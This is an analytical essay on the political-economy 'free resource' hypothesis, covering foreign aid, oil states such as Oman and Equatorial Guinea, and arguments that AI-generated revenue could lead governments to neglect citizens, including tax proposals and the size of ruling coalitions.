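Bermeo argues that treating aid like oil ignores the donor. A donor can give a government money to spend as it likes or fund something the government would not have bought. Dictators prefer unrestricted money. Democratic donors would rather not help a dictator stay in power, but they may agree if they badly want something in return. During the Cold War, Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire received hundreds of millions of dollars a year in exchange for supporting the fight against communists in Angola. After the Soviet Union collapsed, fewer dictators had anything so valuable to offer.

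Bermeo tested this on 129 developing countries between 1973 and 2010, counting a rise of at least three points in the Polity score as democratic change. Based on her coefficients, the table shows how much the odds of such a change differ when a country has twice as much aid or oil income per person.

| | Cold War | After the Cold War |
|---|---|---|
| Aid | −15% | +13% (not significant) |
| Oil | −5% (not significant) | −9% |

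Aid was associated with less democratic change only during the Cold War. The difference between the Cold War and the period after it is statistically significant for aid but not for oil. Bermeo warns against using the oil figures to settle the wider dispute about oil and democracy, because the sample leaves out countries that oil has made too rich to receive aid.

After the Cold War, aid was still associated with less democratic change in the five largest recipients of American military aid each year. This fits the argument, but five countries a year gives at most 90 observations, and at the average rate only about four of them would include a democratic change. Bermeo found a similar pattern with the ten largest recipients.

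She also divided Morrison's data into the same two periods. Grants were associated with regime stability only before 1989, and revenue from state-owned enterprises only after 1991. So Morrison's conclusion that all non-tax revenue has the same effect may result from combining two quite different periods.

How donors deliver aid seems to matter to citizens as well. *Foreign Aid, Oil Revenues, and Political Accountability* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2019) reports seven experiments with citizens and members of parliament in Ghana and Uganda. Participants treated oil money and aid paid to the government similarly. When aid went through non-governmental organisations instead, Ugandans were more willing to take action to support it and expected elites to capture less of it, and Ghanaian members of parliament thought they would have less influence over it. These experiments measure attitudes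 and small actions, not what rulers do when people revolt. Together with Bermeo's results, they suggest that aid is a free resource only when the government can spend it freely. If so, total aid, which Bueno de Mesquita and Smith used, is a poor measure of free resources.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and one autocrat then ruled each country for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most people lived in extreme poverty while the president's small circle kept the oil money.

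Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, use this comparison to ask why some oil-rich rulers spend generously on welfare. They argue that these rulers do so because they fear losing power. Without such a threat, a ruler with oil has little reason to spend the revenue on the public. If an organised movement with popular support tries to take over the central government, the ruler can use welfare to draw people away from it. Rulers without oil may want to do the same, but they have to choose between spending on welfare and spending on the military. Welfare is also less useful against separatists, who mainly want to govern themselves.

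Sultan Said, who ruled Oman when oil was discovered there in the 1960s, refused to spend much on his people. In 1968 defence took 75% of the budget and education 0.8%. He thought schooling would encourage revolt and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." A rebellion had begun in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965, and by 1968 its leaders wanted to take over the whole country. In July 1970, after a second group attacked the army in the north, Said's son Qaboos overthrew him with British support.

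Qaboos began planning schools and clinics within days. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. He also spent heavily on the army. In 1975, the army and other security spending still took up 45% of a much larger budget. By 1976 he had defeated the rebels in Dhofar and suppressed their networks elsewhere.

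British advisers had a strong influence in Oman, so it may not be typical. Eibl and Hertog therefore tested the idea on countries around the world. They compared countries that faced a serious movement against the regime with a weighted mix of countries that had followed a similar path until then but faced no such movement. In the 15 years after the threat began, secondary school enrolment was about 15 percentage points higher in oil-rich countries that faced one than in those that did not. Inequality in health and education also fell, though results for primary schooling were mixed. They found no consistent improvement in countries without oil, or where the movement was separatist.

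This contradicts Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's equations, in which a threatened ruler with few supporters cuts public goods. In the model, a ruler with a large coalition can expand them, but that doesn't explain Oman, where the sultan depended on very few people.

It does not contradict the verbal argument, because a ruler can build clinics and still ban political parties. Eibl and Hertog expect oil-rich rulers to do something like this, because welfare lets them reduce the danger without sharing power. That combination would also fit the weaker link that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith reported for health. But Eibl and Hertog measured only education and health, so testing whether rulers combine welfare with suppression would require tracking press freedom and freedom of assembly in the same countries after the same threats.

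Schools are harder to classify than clinics. If Said was right that education helps people revolt, then education is partly a coordination good, and Qaboos did the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Eibl and Hertog mention research suggesting that governments can also use schools to teach obedience. If so, a threatened ruler might want more of them.

The type of protest may matter too. Eibl and Hertog describe Nimah Mazaheri's 2017 study of yearly changes in welfare in developing countries since 1990. Mazaheri found that oil was associated with more welfare when protests were peaceful and less when they were violent.

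Most statistical studies of resources and welfare do not make such distinctions, and the majority find that resource-rich countries do worse. Eibl and Hertog think many of these studies are biased against oil states because they control for national income. Oil raises income directly, so the studies compare an oil state with a country that became equally rich in some other way and probably had better schools and hospitals for that reason. The few studies that avoid this problem find that resources improve welfare.

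The same objection applies to Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's main test of coordination goods, which also controls for income. Oil exporters may look unfree partly because the test compares them with countries that grew rich through their citizens' work. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith could therefore be overestimating how much oil reduces freedom.

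## How the hypothesis is used in arguments about AI-generated wealth

Several writers on AI expect governments to end up like oil states, with a large income that most citizens do little to produce. Drago and Laine (2025) make the comparison most directly in *The Intelligence Curse*, arguing that once states, companies and other powerful actors have AI that can replace human labour, they will lose their incentive to invest in people.

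The free resource hypothesis supports only part of the intelligence curse argument. The hypothesis concerns press freedom and freedom of assembly under rulers who have few supporters and fear revolt. The intelligence curse argument is mostly about schools, wages and welfare, and it applies to democracies too.

### The argument and its sources

Drago and Laine begin with two reasons why powerful actors look after ordinary people. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten an actor's hold on power by voting or revolting. A state that relies on taxes gains from making its people productive, so it provides schools, roads, courts and a safety net, and protects speech and the flow of information. Similarly, companies compete for workers, which is why some in Silicon Valley offer them free meals and do their laundry.

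A government that gets its revenue from oil gets no return from better schools, so it invests only in what it needs to get the oil to port. Drago and Laine think labour-replacing AI would put other states in the same position. A few companies would earn most of the income, governments would tax those companies, and most people would be unable to sell their labour. AI could be worse than oil because it won't run out, which removes a reason to diversify the economy, and because it could replace the soldiers and officials whom oil states still need.

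One of their main examples is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which they say has $24 trillion in untapped minerals. Their estimate that mining provides about a third of the Congolese state's revenue is more relevant, because a ruler can't spend minerals that are still in the ground.

The chapter of The Intelligence Curse that defines the term cites Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2009 paper only within two quotations from Eibl and Hertog. The first quotation lists the paper among formal models in which oil-rich rulers neglect their people. The second cites it to support the claim that such rulers gain little economically from welfare and dislike its modernising effects. Neither quotation mentions press freedom or freedom of assembly, so readers encounter the hypothesis as a theory about rulers neglecting their people.

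Other AI papers don't cite selectorate theory. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states serve human interests largely because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. They argue that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep their citizens represented. They compare this revenue to oil revenue, citing Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani's 1987 book on rentier states.

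Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, also refer only to rentier states. They write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is badly wrong about Oman, where child mortality is now very low. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, cites neither literature and relies on Acemoglu and Robinson, whose account of democratisation Bueno de Mesquita and Smith wanted to improve on. Ben Garfinkel anticipated much of this in his 2021 essay *Is Democracy a Fad?*, where he argued that democracy has been rare in history and could become rare again if automation made most people's labour worthless.

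So these arguments don't depend on Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model being right. The model is still useful because it separates several things that AI might change: where revenue comes from, whether people's output matters, how likely a revolt is to succeed, and how many supporters a leader needs. It is less useful for companies because employees can quit or strike, but they can't overthrow the firm and take over its budget. Evidence from oil states is therefore a poor guide to how employers would treat them.

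### Is AI income free?

Taxes on AI companies would count as free resources (R in the model) if the companies' output did not depend on residents' work. But the government has to collect those taxes, and an AI company can move its profits more easily than an oil company can move a well. Carvalho describes one way to do this, where a company holds its intellectual property in a tax haven and charges its subsidiaries elsewhere for using it.

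Carvalho expects that even the United States government would have to "strike a deal" with the AI sector to replace lost income tax, and that the companies would gain power over what the government funds. In selectorate theory's terms, the companies' owners would join the winning coalition, and the government would depend more on them and less on its taxpayers.

Most other countries might get no windfall at all. Their position could resemble that of oil producers before the 1970s, when foreign companies kept much of the income. Meanwhile, they would be losing taxes on labour. Irwin and colleagues reproduce a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the largest share of GDP that a government can raise by taxing labour:

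(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to taxation. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 46% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income, and less than 10% when capital receives 90%. Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing consumption while humans are still the main consumers, and later taxing AI capital. A consumption tax is not a free resource as long as people earn the money they spend. If they live on government payments, the tax only recovers part of those payments.

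Governments could run short of money well before AI replaces most workers. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, modelled the European Union, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital. In their main scenario, machines take over another 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services. Output grows by 12%, but the government deficit rises by nearly one percentage point of value added. Tax revenue also grows, but more slowly than the economy, while public services keep up with demand.

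If governments held the real level of services fixed instead, the deficit would fall by 1.5 points. That improvement disappears if foreigners finance all the new capital, because much of the income is then not taxed domestically, and a government in that position looks little like an oil state.

### When people's output stops mattering

AI differs from oil in a way that strengthens Drago and Laine's argument. An oil state has free resources plus whatever it collects from its people, who still produce more when they have roads, schools and a free press. If AI replaced nearly all labour, this second source would disappear, and public goods would no longer bring in any tax revenue.

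In the worked example, a leader with 300 supporters, 1,000 in free resources and no threat of revolt supplies about 384 units of public goods. The last unit costs her 200 but brings back about 128 in taxes, so its net cost is about 72. If AI companies instead paid her a fixed 97,900, the same amount she used to collect from residents, and residents produced nothing she could tax, every unit would cost her the full 200. Under the same equations, she would supply about 154 units and keep about 47,600, up from 15,500.

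Her income is 98,900 in both cases. She keeps more because she spends far less on public goods, even after compensating her supporters with more private goods. This cut doesn't expose her to a threat of revolt, because at 154 units an uprising would have only about a 13% chance of success, too low for the rebels to expect to gain from it.

When the leader received free resources on top of her tax revenue and faced no threat, she supplied more public goods. In this model, a government neglects its people because their productivity has stopped mattering to its budget, and unearned income alone does not cause this neglect. This result differs from the free resource hypothesis and is in some ways more worrying.

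The argument holds only if AI replaces nearly all workers. In the main model of Bastani and colleagues, wages rise as automation advances, and the government still gains from having productive workers.

A ruler might lose another reason to tolerate newspapers. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin argued that dictators without oil use the press to find out which officials are failing. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate much of their administration, partly because AI systems that the government can control would not take bribes or build up power of their own. A ruler with such a bureaucracy would have less need for journalists to check on it.

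### Surveillance and revolt

AI could give a threatened ruler an alternative to cutting public goods. Surveillance could lower ρ(g), the chance that a revolt succeeds at a given level of public goods, and autonomous weapons could raise k, the cost to each rebel, which the model treats as fixed.

Some evidence supports the first of these. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that this reduces unrest.

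Surveillance could lead a ruler to supply more public goods. If it halved a revolt's chance of success in the worked example, the leader with 300 supporters would no longer face a credible threat, and she would supply 384 units of public goods instead of cutting to 234. She could let people travel and communicate because she would not need to keep them disorganised, and she would collect more tax as a result. Surveillance could therefore make the free resource hypothesis less relevant, since the hypothesis makes predictions about rulers who fear revolt.

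This is not very reassuring, because the leader in this calculation still depends on taxes. Without that dependence, she would supply only what keeps her supporters loyal. Surveillance would also remove the pressure that, according to Eibl and Hertog, made Oman's rulers build schools and clinics.

AI might help rebels as well. Drago and Laine cite *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) for the danger to popular resistance. The paper warns of a "despotic Leviathan", a state that uses AI to watch and control society. But it also warns of an "absent Leviathan", in which AI strengthens groups outside the state until the state can no longer govern. If that happened, the chance of a successful revolt would rise.

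### Why democracies need another premise

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that free resources had little effect where coalitions were large. The worked example gives a similar result, even when AI replaces all taxable labour. A leader who needs 5,000 supporters, half the population, supplies about 611 units of public goods when she depends on taxes. If a fixed payment replaces the same amount of tax revenue, she supplies about 577, a fall of about 6%, compared with 60% for the leader who needs 300 supporters. The fall is small because keeping 5,000 people loyal with private goods would cost her far too much.

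For established democracies, the AI argument needs the further premise that automation will reduce the number of people whose support a leader needs. People who lose their jobs can still vote, so if elections remain free, a government still has to win over about as many people as before, even if none of them pays any tax.

Automation could plausibly shrink the coalition, because leaders are held back now partly by other people's ability to refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers and police can disobey orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Automated forces would remove that check, so a president who wanted to ignore an election result would need far fewer people to cooperate.

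Drago and Laine are less certain, and conclude that AI's overall effect on the ease of coups is unclear. They expect AI armies to be more centralised, because fewer people have to go along with an order, but also easier to control, because designers can build limits on their use into the code. Those limits would protect a democracy only if someone other than the leader set them.

For democracies, whether the coalition shrinks matters more than how much money AI brings in. Studies of oil provide little evidence about whether it will shrink, because oil has never allowed a government to do without human soldiers.

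### Schools and welfare versus the freedom to organise

The free resource hypothesis and the intelligence curse predict different things after automation. If a government used AI revenue to pay everyone a generous income while banning protests and independent newspapers, this would fit the verbal version of the free resource hypothesis but count against the intelligence curse as a prediction about living standards. If a government closed its schools but left the press alone, the reverse would be true. The evidence so far fits the first case at least as well as the second, because Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found no strong link between free resources and health, and Eibl and Hertog found that some threatened oil states expanded education.

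Kulveit and colleagues explain why generous payments might still leave people worse off politically. If citizens lived mainly on what the state gave them, they would lose their economic leverage over the state and become dependent on it. A basic income could solve poverty and also make protest riskier. That risk is closer to Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's concern than closed schools are.

The two theories overlap on speech. Drago and Laine say that tax-dependent states protect speech, among other things, for economic reasons. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe the same mechanism in their verbal argument, but their formal model does not establish it.

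### Norway, Oman and competition

Norway is the obvious counterexample. According to The Intelligence Curse, oil provides about 30% of the state's revenue, and its sovereign wealth fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine reply that Norway had a stable democracy and a capable bureaucracy before it found oil, and that few countries can copy this.

The reply is true, but it matters less for AI than for oil. Many of the countries likely to collect large AI revenues, including the United States, are already democracies. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but relatively democratic ones did not. This agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's results for large coalitions.

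Norway also makes Drago and Laine's proposed warning sign hard to use. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, and they say the curse will be taking hold when this share looks more like the resource share in Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Congo. People in these three countries live under very different conditions, so we can't tell from the revenue share alone which of them an AI-rich state would resemble.

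However, Norway doesn't show what happens in the extreme case. If oil provides 30% of its revenue, 70% comes from elsewhere, and most Norwegian adults still do work that someone needs. Drago and Laine treat a richer, more unequal Norway as the best case after AI replaces labour. Everyone would live well, but people who started without capital would have almost no chance of changing their position.

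A different objection is that Oman's people gained schools and clinics after a threat of revolt. Drago and Laine give three reasons not to rely on this. The ruler's underlying incentives stay the same, the regime can return to repression later, and AI would help states detect threats and defeat armed uprisings. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because Qaboos had defeated the rebels by 1976 and child mortality was still falling decades later. The third is stronger, but it is about surveillance and weapons, so it would apply even to a state without AI revenue.

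Another objection is that AI companies aren't really rentiers. The owner of an oil field can pump oil from it for years, whereas an AI company has to keep spending on better models or lose its customers to a rival. If competition kept prices close to costs, there would be much less rent for companies to keep or governments to tax. Drago and Laine expect the leading companies to collect rents from the whole economy, which requires fairly weak competition.

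Carvalho considers both possibilities and thinks cheap, widely available AI would greatly reduce its developers' market power. But competition wouldn't necessarily help workers. Developers would spend their revenue on chips and electricity, and firms in other industries could replace their staff more cheaply. The objection weakens the comparison with oil more than it weakens the prediction that people will lose economic leverage.

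### Which term would the remedies change?

Drago and Laine want to spread AI widely, first by building tools that make people more productive and later by giving everyone control over their own AI systems. In the model, the first step would preserve the link between public goods and taxable output. The government has a reason to let people meet and exchange information if this helps them do better work with AI.

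Giving everyone shares in AI companies would not have the same effect. The government would collect taxes from millions of shareholders, but their dividends would be just as large under censorship, and their work and freedoms would add nothing to the government's revenue. Shares might give people the means to resist, provided the government couldn't confiscate them.

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models at the point of sale. A token is the small unit of text by which companies bill for this use. At a 10% rate, a company would pay the government 10 cents for every dollar it billed. The tax would apply only to final consumption. Each country would collect it on AI used by customers there, so countries without their own AI companies would benefit. Cloud computing firms would check the number of tokens and report the tax owed. If they couldn't verify the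 number, the government would charge a standard amount, an idea borrowed from how Norway taxes oil.

This tax would help to replace lost income tax, but for a ruler with few supporters it could also increase R. A handful of foreign companies would pay it, and the ruler would need little public cooperation to collect it. The revenue would depend on residents having money to spend on AI, which makes it less free than oil, but it wouldn't depend much on whether they were allowed to hold meetings. According to the hypothesis, the same tax would be fairly safe in a country with a large coalition and more dangerous in one without.

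Other proposals are meant to protect the size of the coalition. Drago and Laine want to make institutions more democratic, and Carvalho suggests choosing some legislators by lot. A lottery could make it harder for AI companies to buy a lasting group of allies, but it wouldn't by itself increase the number of people whose support a leader needs.
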